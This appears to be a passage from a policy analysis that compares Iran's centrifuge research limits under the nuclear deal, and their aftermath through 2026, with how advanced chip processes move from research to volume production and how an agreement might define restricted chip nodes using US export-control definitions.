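The same difference appeared at the main plant. The IAEA (2020) verified that Iran began feeding uranium into a cascade of 174 IR-2ms there on 14 November 2020. By 21 April 2021, Iran had installed six cascades of IR-2ms, up to 1,044 machines, and two of IR-4s, up to 348, according to the IAEA (2021). Voûte and Lincy report that the plant already had six large IR-2m cascades in August 2013, though Iran never used those cascades to enrich uranium. About 1,000 machines went into storage under the deal, and Iran presumably reinstalled many of them.

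A law that Iran passed in December 2020 provides a rough test of what it could build on demand. The law required 1,000 IR-2ms within three months and 1,000 IR-6s by the end of 2021. Iran reached the first target within about a month of the deadline. The Arms Control Association (2022) reported that Iran had 189 IR-6s at Fordow in November 2021, and the cascade at Natanz had 164 that August. The total of 353 was about a third of the second target.

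### How much of the delay came from the limits

Iran's earlier centrifuges give some idea of how quickly it might have developed the IR-6 without the deal. Voûte and Lincy date the first small cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s to early 2009. Iran had a full test cascade of IR-2ms about two and a half years later, by October 2011, and one of IR-4s after more than four and a half years, by November 2013. It was testing small cascades of IR-6s by August 2013 but did not have a full one until 2021, about eight years later.

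If Iran had developed the IR-6 as quickly as either older machine, it would have had a full cascade between early 2016 and the middle of 2018. By this measure, the delay was three to five and a half years. Voûte and Lincy give the dates but do not make this comparison. The JCPOA's research limits lasted three years and eight months, and the interim agreement had restricted Iran for about two years before that. This suggests that the limits delayed the IR-6 for roughly as long as they were in force, and not much longer.

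The limits did not cause all of the delay. The bellows would have broken even without a deal, and Iran might still have spent part of those years on repairs. Engineering trouble almost certainly explains the IR-8's delay. Fourteen months after Iran dropped the limits, the IAEA still found only one IR-8 under test, and Iran was not accumulating uranium from it.

Sanctions are a weaker explanation for the IR-6's slow progress. Voûte and Lincy judge that trade restrictions slowed Iran's centrifuge work, particularly before Iran could make its own components. In 2013, two years after it claimed to produce carbon fibre at home, Iran was still looking abroad for high-grade carbon fibre and winding machines. But IR-6 testing stayed flat after January 2016, when the UN, the EU and the United States eased their sanctions, and grew quickly after September 2019, when US sanctions were back in force.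 If sanctions had been the main obstacle, testing should have grown faster while they were eased than after they returned.

Sabotage does not explain the early years either. Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on Natanz, came in 2010, well before the deal. In June 2021 a small drone reportedly struck a complex near Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran blamed Israel. The strike may be one reason Iran missed its target of 1,000 IR-6s that year. By November the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the complex was making advanced centrifuges again, but a senior diplomat said the IAEA could not tell whether it was, because Iran would not let inspectors in. Radio Farda's Persian-language news report *آژانس* covers both accounts.

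The limits are therefore the most likely reason the IR-6 stayed at about 10 machines from 2016 to 2019. They had much less effect on the IR-8, which did not work well enough for Iran to reach the limits.

### What Iran could not give back

Governments can reverse many violations of a deal like this one. Iran could have put its centrifuges back in storage under IAEA seal, and diluted its enriched uranium or shipped it abroad. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2021) estimated that Iran could undo its violations within about three months, except for the knowledge its engineers had gained from building and testing the machines. They had learned, for example, which bellows crack and how an IR-6 behaves among a hundred others, and they would still know this after the machines were gone. A chipmaker's engineers who had brought a new process node to a good yield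 would likewise keep what they had learned.

Iran had also kept designing new centrifuges, which the deal allowed as long as it did so only on computers. In November 2019, about two months after it dropped the research limits, Iran gave the IAEA a list of 15 centrifuge types at the pilot plant. The parties had agreed on descriptions of only eight. One of the additions, the IR-3, was a design from 2008. Most of the others were variants of the IR-6 and IR-8, but the list also included the IR-9, which Iran claims can produce 40 to 50 SWU a year. By November 2020 Iran was feeding uranium into a single IR-9. Iran had probably done much of the design work while the limits were still in force.

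The Arms Control Association thought this knowledge might have "a slight impact" on the 12-month breakout time if Iran returned fully to the deal. Inspectors would immediately notice if Iran took advanced centrifuges out of storage. The association also took the large number of designs under test as a sign that Iran had not yet chosen a successor to the IR-1. A year later it held to this view, but it had earlier warned that several violations would give Iran expertise that could not be reversed, and it now wrote that they already had.

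Early measurements fit this view reasonably well. In June 2020, when the IR-6 cascade had grown to 135 machines, Iran Watch's *Analysis of the IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* found that Iran's total capacity had risen by only about 5% over the quarter and that breakout time had fallen slightly. But the association's estimate assumed a restored deal, with the extra machines in storage, the uranium stock back under 300 kg and inspectors visiting daily. The parties never restored the deal, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

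Critics worried more about what the permitted tests would lead to. In FDD's *Ensuring Iran's Enrichment R&D is for Peaceful Purposes* (2017), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that at its current rate of testing Iran could have a demonstration plant of 1,000 IR-8s in three or four years, which would have three times the capacity of the installed IR-1s and cut breakout time to three or four months. He quoted Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, as saying that Iran could return to "a much higher position technologically speaking" if the deal failed. Salehi also claimed that Iran could install 100,000 SWU of annual capacity in one year.

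The Institute for Science and International Security made a similar estimate of four months for the end of year 13, in January 2029, but it assumed that Iran would comply fully with the deal and would get most of its planned 14,567 SWU a year from IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges.

Heinonen forecast an IR-8 plant that never appeared. Nearly four years after the forecast, Iran had one IR-8 running on uranium. But he also warned, correctly, that Iran could already deploy IR-2ms in large numbers and that only the deal prevented it.

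Iran reached roughly the capacity that the Institute had expected in 2029, but more than seven years early. In the second half of 2021 it had installed 1,044 IR-2ms, 501 IR-4s and 353 IR-6s. With the Institute's estimates for machines in full-size cascades, they come to:

- IR-2m: 1,044 × 3.7 = about 3,860 SWU a year
- IR-4: 501 × 3.8 = about 1,900 SWU a year
- IR-6: 353 × 6.5 = about 2,290 SWU a year

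Iran was also operating about 6,000 IR-1s, which added 5,400 to 6,000 SWU a year and brought the total to between 13,500 and 14,000. This total is not the Institute's calculation, and it combines counts from August and November. Working capacity was lower because Iran was not running every installed machine. Breakout time by November 2021 was probably well below the Institute's estimate of four months, because Iran's uranium stock was no longer as small as the estimate assumed. Iran then had about 11 times the permitted amount of uranium enriched up to 5%, as well as 113.8 kg at up to 20% and 17.7 kg at up to 60%.

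These numbers support the critics' expectation that Iran would expand quickly, but only partly support their explanation. More than 70% of the advanced capacity came from IR-2ms and IR-4s, which Iran had already run in full-size cascades before the deal. The IR-6, which the deal gave Iran much more room to develop, supplied the rest. If the negotiators had banned all testing in 2015 and left the old machines in storage, Iran could still have made most of this expansion. Destroying those machines would have slowed the expansion more than a stricter limit on tests would have.

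The IR-6 still mattered more than its share of capacity suggests. From April 2021, Iran used IR-4s and IR-6s at the pilot plant to enrich uranium to 60%. Voûte and Lincy took the move from testing to production as a sign that Iran was confident in the machines, though they thought domestic politics and a wish for negotiating leverage might also have contributed.

### Strikes, renewed sanctions and missing inspectors

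IAEA monitoring outlasted the research limits by about 17 months. In November 2020 the IAEA could still verify how many centrifuges Iran had in each cascade and monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, even as Iran used them for cascades that the deal forbade. But some of the carbon fibre for the tubes now came from stock that the agency did not have under surveillance. After Iran ended the deal's transparency measures in February 2021, it kept making recordings for the agency for a time, but it would hand them over only if the parties restored the deal and lifted sanctions.

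On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its inspection obligations under its safeguards agreement with the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month because of the danger, and Iran then restricted cooperation. UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel started a second war on 28 February 2026, that a ceasefire followed in April, and that the United States later resumed its strikes. It also reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the first such referral in two decades.

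The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant whose location the IAEA knew, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) quotes IAEA director general Rafael Grossi as telling the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of repair or reconstruction at the damaged sites. But the agency was relying on satellite images, which Grossi warned could not replace visits.

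No reliable public count exists of the centrifuges that survived. Satellites can show a new roof on a building but not how many rotors Iran had stored elsewhere. The IAEA has also lacked a complete view of rotor production since early 2021. According to Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, the agency cannot verify whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium.

A particular worry is the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the IAEA wrote that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In March, Grossi said the agency thought much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels.

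Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA has not been able to check on it since. Such a stock makes even a small number of advanced centrifuges dangerous. The separative work formula implies that enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the work of reaching 90% from natural uranium. The 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s that the deal would have let Iran test from July 2024 would have needed more than eight years to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, but only about a month from uranium at 60%. The allowance was safe largely because other parts of the deal kept Iran's stock small and its enrichment level low.

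Inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited twice in the three months before the November report. Before June 2025, they inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The same article reports that no negotiations on international limits on Iran's nuclear work have begun since the war started in February. In the November report, Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions.

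## How a chip process moves from research to volume production

Iran needed about eight years to get from small test cascades of IR-6 centrifuges to a full-size one, partly because of the deal. A new chip process takes almost as long. C.C. Wei, chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process, building factories for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and it did 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

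TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, is a useful example because it recently reached volume production and TSMC published some test results during its development. TSMC didn't publish the number of wafers it used in development, which chipmakers usually keep secret. According to its annual report for 2025, the company registered 656,387 trade secrets in its internal system between 2013 and 2025. Some of the information missing for N2 is available for Intel's competing process, 18A.

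### From a new transistor to a memory test chip

Work on N2 started with a new kind of transistor. Lammers reported in Semiconductor Digest that TSMC had used FinFETs since its 16 nm process. In a FinFET, current flows through a thin upright fin, and the gate that switches the current on and off covers three of the fin's sides. In N2, the current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control and reduces the current that leaks through when the transistor is off.

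Ideas for new chip processes start in laboratories, long before anyone plans a factory. TSMC's annual report describes experimental transistors from 2025 that use carbon nanotubes or materials a few atoms thick in place of silicon. Some of this research may not reach products for ten years or more. Universities do part of the research, and TSMC has projects with over 30 foreign universities and joint research centres at four in Taiwan, where more than 400 professors and 5,200 students have taken part. An experiment at this stage may need only a few working transistors.

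Engineers then simulate a promising transistor to rule out poor designs before using any wafers. They also run parts of the process separately, such as only the steps that form the lowest layer of wiring. These partial runs, called short loops, can produce results much sooner than a complete run, which may take more than three months.

Once the parts work, engineers join them into a full sequence, or baseline, and start making test chips. The usual test chip is a block of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. It repeats one small circuit millions of times, so a tester can find which copies have failed, and engineers can examine those spots under a microscope. The wafers also carry simple test structures, such as single wires and transistors, that help engineers find which step went wrong.

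TSMC used a 256-megabit SRAM as a test chip for N2. AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* reports that the SRAM's average yield rose from around 35% in April 2023 to 70% in March 2024, and soon passed 80% in some batches. N2 was still more than a year from volume production.

TSMC also made a test chip with processor circuits, containing more than 3 billion logic gates. By December 2024, the test chips had passed a 1,000-hour reliability test, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. In this kind of test, chips run hot for about six weeks so that they age faster than in normal use, and extra wafers would not make the test shorter.

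### Customers design before the process is ready

Customers have to start designing before the process is finished, because a complex chip also takes years to design. The chipmaker therefore gives them a process design kit, which contains the design rules (such as how close together two wires may be) and models of how the transistors behave. Customers use it with their design software and receive better versions of the kit as the process improves.

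Intel's next process, 14A, is an example. Kundu reported in *Intel says 14A is on track for 2028 risk production* that customers already had version 0.5 of the process design kit. Intel released version 0.9 in autumn 2026 and plans version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* explains that version 0.9 uses measurements from real wafers instead of theoretical models, so customers can now design products with more confidence and will probably need fewer corrections. Version 1.0 is supposed to confirm that the process is ready for high-volume manufacturing.

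Customers also make their own test chips. To save money, a chipmaker can put designs from several customers on the same wafer, which is called a shuttle. TSMC runs shuttles for universities and in 2025 opened its 7 nm process to them. That process is still advanced but is three generations behind N2 (5 nm and 3 nm came in between), so academics can test new circuits on real wafers without access to the newest node.

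The customers of a new process usually remain anonymous. Wei said in July 2026 that makers of smartphone and AI chips were showing strong interest in A14, TSMC's successor to N2, and were sending in designs ahead of schedule, but he named none of them. Intel's chief executive did not name the companies interested in 14A either. Elon Musk, however, has said that Terafab, a planned chip factory involving Tesla, SpaceX and Intel, would use 18A and 14A.

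### Risk production and volume manufacture

Risk production is the first small-scale manufacture of chips with a process that has not yet passed all its tests. The risk is that engineers may still change the process and have to throw the chips away. N2 had reached this stage by December 2024. Intel's 18A reached it in spring 2025, according to *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

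TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that production started near Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan, although observers had expected it to start at a fab beside TSMC's research centre in Hsinchu. Sales of N2 chips took several more months to appear, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* gives N2's share of sales.

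| Date | What TSMC had achieved with N2 |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 35% yield on the memory test chip |
| March 2024 | About 70% yield on the same chip |
| Around mid-2024 | Over 80% in some batches |
| December 2024 | Risk production under way and the 1,000-hour test passed |
| Late 2025 | Start of volume production |
| April to June 2026 | 3% of TSMC's sales |
| July to September 2026 | 8% of TSMC's sales |

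N2 went from a memory test chip that mostly failed to volume production in about two and a half years. The factories had to be under construction well before the results were known. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A company that waits for a proven process before it starts building would fall years behind its competitors.

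TSMC expanded N2 production quickly once the process worked. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five N2 fabs were due to start ramping up in 2026. TSMC also claims that N2 yields are improving faster than its 3 nm yields did. According to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*, a Taiwanese news report, the company expects N2 family capacity to more than double in 2027.

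Wafer counts are easier to find for volume production than for development, though many come from analysts. HWCooling's *Intel reportedly solves the yield issues of its 1.8nm process* reports an estimate by BlueFin Research Partners, an investment research firm, that Intel was aiming for 24,000 to 30,000 wafers a month on 18A. The same article reports that TSMC plans to reach 180,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process by the end of 2026. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers across all its processes in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.5 million a month, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC*.

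Development continues after volume production starts. TSMC's annual report describes N2 development in 2025, the year volume production began, as moving from "baseline consolidation" to "yield enhancement". Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind* reports that Intel began raising output of 18A in 2025 while yields were still too low to be commercially comfortable, and did not expect them to reach the industry's usual level until 2027.

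### Defects and yield

Yield learning is the work of finding out what ruins chips and getting rid of the causes. The simplest formula for yield assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A · D)

Y is the share of chips that work, A is the area of one chip in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A times D is the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the formula gives the probability that a chip has none.

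TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* puts D between 0.1 and 0.2 for mature processes. Suppose an AI chip has an area of 8 cm², close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that a wafer holds sixty of them. Suppose also that D is 0.4 during development and eventually falls to 0.1:

- D = 0.4: Y = exp(−3.2) = 4%, or two or three working chips per wafer
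- D = 0.1: Y = exp(−0.8) = 45%, or 27 working chips per wafer

With a quarter of the defects, the fab gets 11 times as many working chips. The same improvement would raise the yield of a 1 cm² phone chip only from 67% to 90%. This is probably one reason why TSMC usually introduces a process with small mobile chips, as Jacobs notes. With N2, however, it planned for both phone and AI chips from the start.

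Improving an existing process can therefore raise the output of AI chips more than moving to a new one. N2 fits at least 15% more circuitry into a given area than the 3 nm process, and TSMC expects A14 to add close to 20% to that. If engineers instead halved the defects of an existing process from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre, each wafer would give 27 large AI chips instead of 12. (This is only a comparison of chip numbers. A new node also makes each chip better, and A14 should need 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, which matters to data centres that are short of electricity.)

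The formula usually predicts too few working chips because, according to a forum post on TechPowerUp, real defects tend to cluster on some chips and leave others untouched. Chipmakers compare several formulas with their own data and choose the one that fits best. Many AI chips also have spare processing units, so a chip with one bad unit can still be sold with that unit switched off.

Even so, the formula helps interpret TSMC's memory results. A rise in yield from 35% to 70% on the same test chip implies that defects fell by about two-thirds in 11 months. The formula also shows that N2 was still far from ready for large chips. TSMC's summary of its N2 research paper gives a memory density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre, so 256 megabits would take up only about 7 mm². If a chip of that size had a yield of 80%, there would be more than three defects per square centimetre, and practically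 every 8 cm² chip would fail. The test chip was probably bigger than its memory, but even if it was ten times that size, the yield of an 8 cm² chip would have been only about 7%.

TSMC reported in July 2026 that A14's yield on a 256-megabit SRAM was close to 90%. That is good for a process due to enter volume production in 2028, and better than N2's yield at a similar stage, but it does not mean that TSMC could make large AI chips with A14 now.

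### What only large numbers of wafers show

Some faults are rare. Suppose that a fault ruins one wafer in every thousand. If engineers run 100 wafers, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it at all. To have a 95% chance, they need about 3,000 wafers. A development line that processes 100 wafers a week would take 30 weeks to get there, while a fab that processes 15,000 a month would take six days. (The numbers for the fault and the development line are hypothetical.)

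Other faults appear because a large fab uses many copies of each machine. One etching machine may remove slightly more material than the machine beside it, and each may drift as its parts wear. Engineers can't find most of these differences on a development line with only one or two such machines. They have to match the fab's machines to each other, and do it again when production starts at another site.

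Intel's 18A process had this kind of variation, with yields that differed from wafer to wafer, and Intel was still working on the problem after volume production began. BlueFin reported in 2026 that Intel had solved it and that 18A's defect density had probably fallen to the range of a mature process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* cautioned that consistent wafers make production more predictable but do not prove that defects are as low as Intel wants. It also noted that Intel had once said yield was improving by 7% a month. If each month's yield is 7% higher than the last, yield doubles in about ten months.

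When engineers change an early step, they may have to wait three months for the finished chips. A fab can test many changes side by side, but if each change depends on the result of the previous one, the fab can complete only about four rounds a year. Short loops avoid some of this waiting.

Centrifuge engineers also learn from running many machines together, but for a different reason. The machines in a cascade share a flow of gas, so one that breaks down can disturb the others, and Iran's IR-2ms and IR-4s did worse in full-size cascades. Wafers don't affect each other much, so running more of them helps mainly by revealing rare faults and small differences between chipmaking machines.

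Engineers can also learn more from a small sample of chips than from a small sample of centrifuges. Iran's engineers had only one IR-8 to study. A single 256-megabit memory contains about 1.6 billion transistors, assuming the usual six per bit, and one wafer can hold many such memories. A few wafers are therefore enough to measure how fast the transistors switch and how much current they leak, and to find the most common defects. A limit on test wafers would do little to slow this early learning unless it was very low, but it would have much more effect on the later work of making a process reliable across a whole fab.

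Simulation can replace some of the experiments in both fields. Iran kept designing centrifuges on computers while the deal restricted its tests, and chip customers can use a simulated process to start work on a product. But a model of a new transistor is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on. Simulation also can't easily predict which machine will start shedding particles after six months of use.

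### Who runs the development lines

Large chipmakers do most of this work themselves. TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, around US$7.7 billion at NT$32 to the dollar. Its central research organisation develops new processes and packaging, and engineers at its fabs improve existing processes. Intel's main development fab is D1X in Oregon. BlueFin believes Intel also makes 18A chips there for sale, so the building probably serves as both a development line and a factory. Intel makes the rest of its 18A chips at Fab 52 in Arizona.

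Several chipmakers can also share a pilot line. The best-known example is imec, a research centre in Belgium that TSMC's annual report lists among its long-standing partners. Competing chipmakers work there alongside the companies that supply their machines and materials, usually on technology that is still years from production. The Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State plays a similar role for IBM and its partners. IBM developed a 2 nm test chip there, which it announced in 2021. IBM no longer makes chips in volume, so it licensed its 2 nm technology to Rapidus, a company founded in Japan in 2022 with government support. Rapidus has built a pilot line in Hokkaido and wants to turn it into a commercial factory.

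Such partnerships spread knowledge of a new process well beyond the company that will use it. Suppliers of machines, materials and design software and the first customers all learn something about it. TSMC lists 13 partners for design software and 37 for ready-made circuit designs.

### Production and development in late 2026

Chipmakers now name their newest processes in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 and 14A are "1.4 nm" processes and 18A is "1.8 nm". Processes with the same label can differ in performance. Jones (2025) judged in *IEDM 2025* that N2 was potentially the densest of the 2 nm-class processes.

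The table combines company statements with press reports of them. The details of Samsung's SF2Z and TSMC's A16 come from *先探投資週刊* (2026), a Taiwanese investment weekly. Futurum's *Will Intel 18A-P Risk Production Bring External Foundry Customers Through the Door?* provides the details of 18A-P, an improved 18A. Intel (2026) gives the date for 18A-PT, a version for stacked chips.

| Process | Company | Stage |
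|---|---|---|
| N3 | TSMC | In volume production |
| N2 | TSMC | In volume production since late 2025 |
| 18A | Intel | In volume production since late 2025 |
| N2P, an improved N2 | TSMC | Volume production planned for the second half of 2026 |
| A16 | TSMC | Ready for production in the second half of 2026; volume depends on customers |
| 18A-P | Intel | In risk production since mid-2026 |
| SF2Z | Samsung | Planned for 2027 |
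| A14 | TSMC | In development; risk production in 2027, volume in 2028 |
| 14A | Intel | In development; risk production in the second half of 2027, volume in 2028 |
| 18A-PT | Intel | In development; risk production in 2028 |
| A13 and A12, based on A14 | TSMC | In development; volume in 2029 |
| 10A and 7A | Intel | In early development |

Chipmakers announce future production dates partly to win customers and reassure investors, so these dates deserve some caution. In spring 2026, Intel planned risk production of 14A for 2028 and volume production for 2029. Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* reports that by July Intel had moved both dates up by a year. The company has missed targets before, as when it cancelled volume production of 20A, the process before 18A, to save money.

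TSMC develops packaging on a separate schedule from its chip processes. Its main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, uses a shared connecting layer. According to the investment weekly, TSMC now mass-produces packages with a connecting layer 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, with a yield above 98%. For 2028, it plans a layer 14 times that exposure area, with up to 20 stacks of memory. *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Chang, Chung and Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC is also developing another assembly method and needs about a year to bring it to commercial production. So packaging could improve AI chips at least once before A14 arrives.

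"Sub-3 nm research" therefore now includes the daily work of reducing defects in N2 and 18A, which are already in commercial production, as well as the development of A14 and 14A and laboratory work on carbon nanotubes. A ban on all research below 3 nm would stop engineers from improving factories that are already running, but if the ban exempted processes in production, they could keep increasing the number of AI chips per wafer.

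## Defining the restricted advance: nodes, lithography and packaging

"IR-6" was a usable legal term in the Iran deal because the parties had agreed on a written description of the machine. An agreement on chips would need an equivalent of the list "IR-4, IR-5, IR-6, IR-8", and no treaty contains one. US export rules are the nearest working model. They restrict what companies send abroad and don't limit development at home, but officials have had to define advanced chips, machines and know-how precisely enough to apply the rules to real products. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the controls, says in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that their purpose is to restrict China's military modernisation while interfering with trade no more than necessary.

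Drafters could define a restricted process by its name, its physical dimensions, the structure of its transistors or the measured performance of its chips. (The sample rules that begin with "Restrict" are illustrations and come from no agreement, except where the text attributes them to the US rules.)

### Names

A rule based on names would be the shortest:

Restrict process P if its owner markets it as "2 nm" or smaller.

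Companies choose their own node names. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7". A limit on "7 nm and below" would have covered that process only after the announcement, although the wafers were the same. The limit would also miss a better process sold under an old name, and companies would have a good reason to keep old names once a smaller number meant inspections.

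The US rules avoid this by tying "node" to a figure in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap, so a company can't escape the rules by renaming its process. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version current to 11 August 2026, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if its transistors are non-planar (built upwards from the surface, as FinFETs are) or its node is 16/14 nm or less. Using the roadmap works for 16 nm because fabs were already making such chips in 2016. It would work less well for a limit at 2 nm or 1.4 nm, because the 2016 roadmap could only forecast what those generations would look like.

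The US government uses a second definition in the rules for its chip subsidies, which count a logic chip as "legacy" if it is of the 28 nm generation or older (eCFR). A planar 22 nm chip is therefore neither legacy under these rules nor advanced under the first definition. This does little harm while the two definitions serve separate purposes, but a treaty that used both terms would need a rule for the chips in between.

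### Physical dimensions

The most useful dimensions are the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and the metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest layer of wiring. Chip designers build logic from small standard blocks called cells. If G is the gate pitch, M the metal pitch and T the number of wires that fit across the height of a cell, then

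transistor density is roughly proportional to 1 / (G × M × T)

A chipmaker can therefore increase density without shrinking either pitch. Cutting the cell height from 7.5 wires to 6 gives 25% more transistors in the same area.

For this reason, a rule should probably use density itself. Mark Bohr of Intel proposed a standard measure in 2017 that combines two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop (a larger circuit that stores one bit):

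D = 0.6 × (transistors in the gate / area of the gate) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop / area of the flip-flop)

A possible rule would then be:

Restrict process P if D is more than 10% above that of the densest process in volume production when the agreement begins.

A limit on transistor density could wrongly cover a university group that draws a few very closely spaced transistors with an electron beam but is nowhere near able to make a chip. Drafters could solve this by applying the rule only to processes that produce complete working circuits.

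The rule would also miss improvements that don't change the spacing. When TSMC moved from its 20 nm to its 16 nm process, it kept a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm. The improvement came mainly from the FinFET, which switched faster and leaked less current.

The US definitions of advanced memory rely on dimensions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has had to revise them. NAND flash, which is used for storage, counts as advanced at 128 layers or more. DRAM, a computer's working memory, used to count as advanced if its half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) was 18 nm or less. The Bureau (2024) replaced this test in December 2024, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended the new rules six weeks later.

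DRAM now counts as advanced if it meets any of three conditions:

- each memory cell covers less than 0.0026 square micrometres
- the chip, package or stack holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- a die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires that pass through the silicon

The December version set the cell-area limit at 0.0019 square micrometres. A typical DRAM cell has an area of six times the square of the half-pitch, which is 0.0019 square micrometres at 18 nm, so the Bureau had at first only restated the old 18 nm limit in a form that was easier to measure. The January figure corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm and so covers older memory too. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, earlier controls had concentrated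 on processors and left stacked memory under-regulated. The density limit addresses this gap because it applies to the capacity of a whole stack divided by its footprint, so a manufacturer can't stay under it by stacking older dies.

### Transistor structure

The third approach looks at how the transistor works. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a gate-all-around transistor as one whose gate surrounds every channel that carries current. As a rule for an agreement, this would read:

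Restrict process P if it makes transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

A laboratory can check this by cutting through a chip and examining it under an electron microscope, and the result doesn't depend on how the process is marketed. The rule would cover both TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A.

The United States has controlled the technology for making gate-all-around transistors since 6 September 2024, when a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took effect. The controls apply worldwide, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The current wording, in the control list on the eCFR website, covers the knowledge needed to develop or produce these transistors at a wafer factory, including process recipes, which are the settings for each manufacturing step. It excludes chip layouts and design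 software (some of which other entries control), and knowledge used to maintain or qualify machines. Process design kits are also mostly excluded. The Iran deal drew a similar line between computer models and prototypes.

The list also has to exclude modern flash memory. Its vertical transistors have gates that surround their channels, so the definition would wrongly cover it, even though it has nothing to do with 2 nm logic. The broader test for non-planar transistors also covers too much, including Intel's 22 nm process, which went into production with FinFETs around 2011.

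A rule based on gate-all-around transistors would miss TSMC's 3 nm processes, which still use FinFETs. It also couldn't distinguish N2 from its successor A14, because both use them. Transistor structure gives drafters one clear line, but a staged limit needs several, and the industry changes the basic structure only about once a decade.

### Measured performance

The US rules for AI chips use performance. The eCFR defines "total processing performance" (TPP) as

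TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

and "performance density" as TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. Otherwise, a designer could lower the density by adding a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

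This definition has changed too. The first version, from October 2022, combined a performance limit with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but had a slower link to other chips. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange limit and introduced performance density as a measure.

The rule wrongly covers some gaming chips. Nvidia sells its RTX 4090 graphics card to gamers, but the card scores about 5,300, which is above the limit. The rules partly correct for this, since chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800 and may qualify for a licence exception if they score higher.

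The greater difficulty for a limit on development is that the test applies to a chip, not to the process that made it. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores only 280. A company could bring a new process to volume production with phone chips without making anything that exceeded the threshold. By then, its engineers would have done most of the work needed to make AI chips.

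The fab may also not know what a customer's chip can do. The January 2025 rule therefore makes a chip manufacturer presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's performance, or the fab or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company can estimate the number by multiplying the area of the die by the highest transistor density the process allows. If the estimate is too high, it can count the transistors in the design file.

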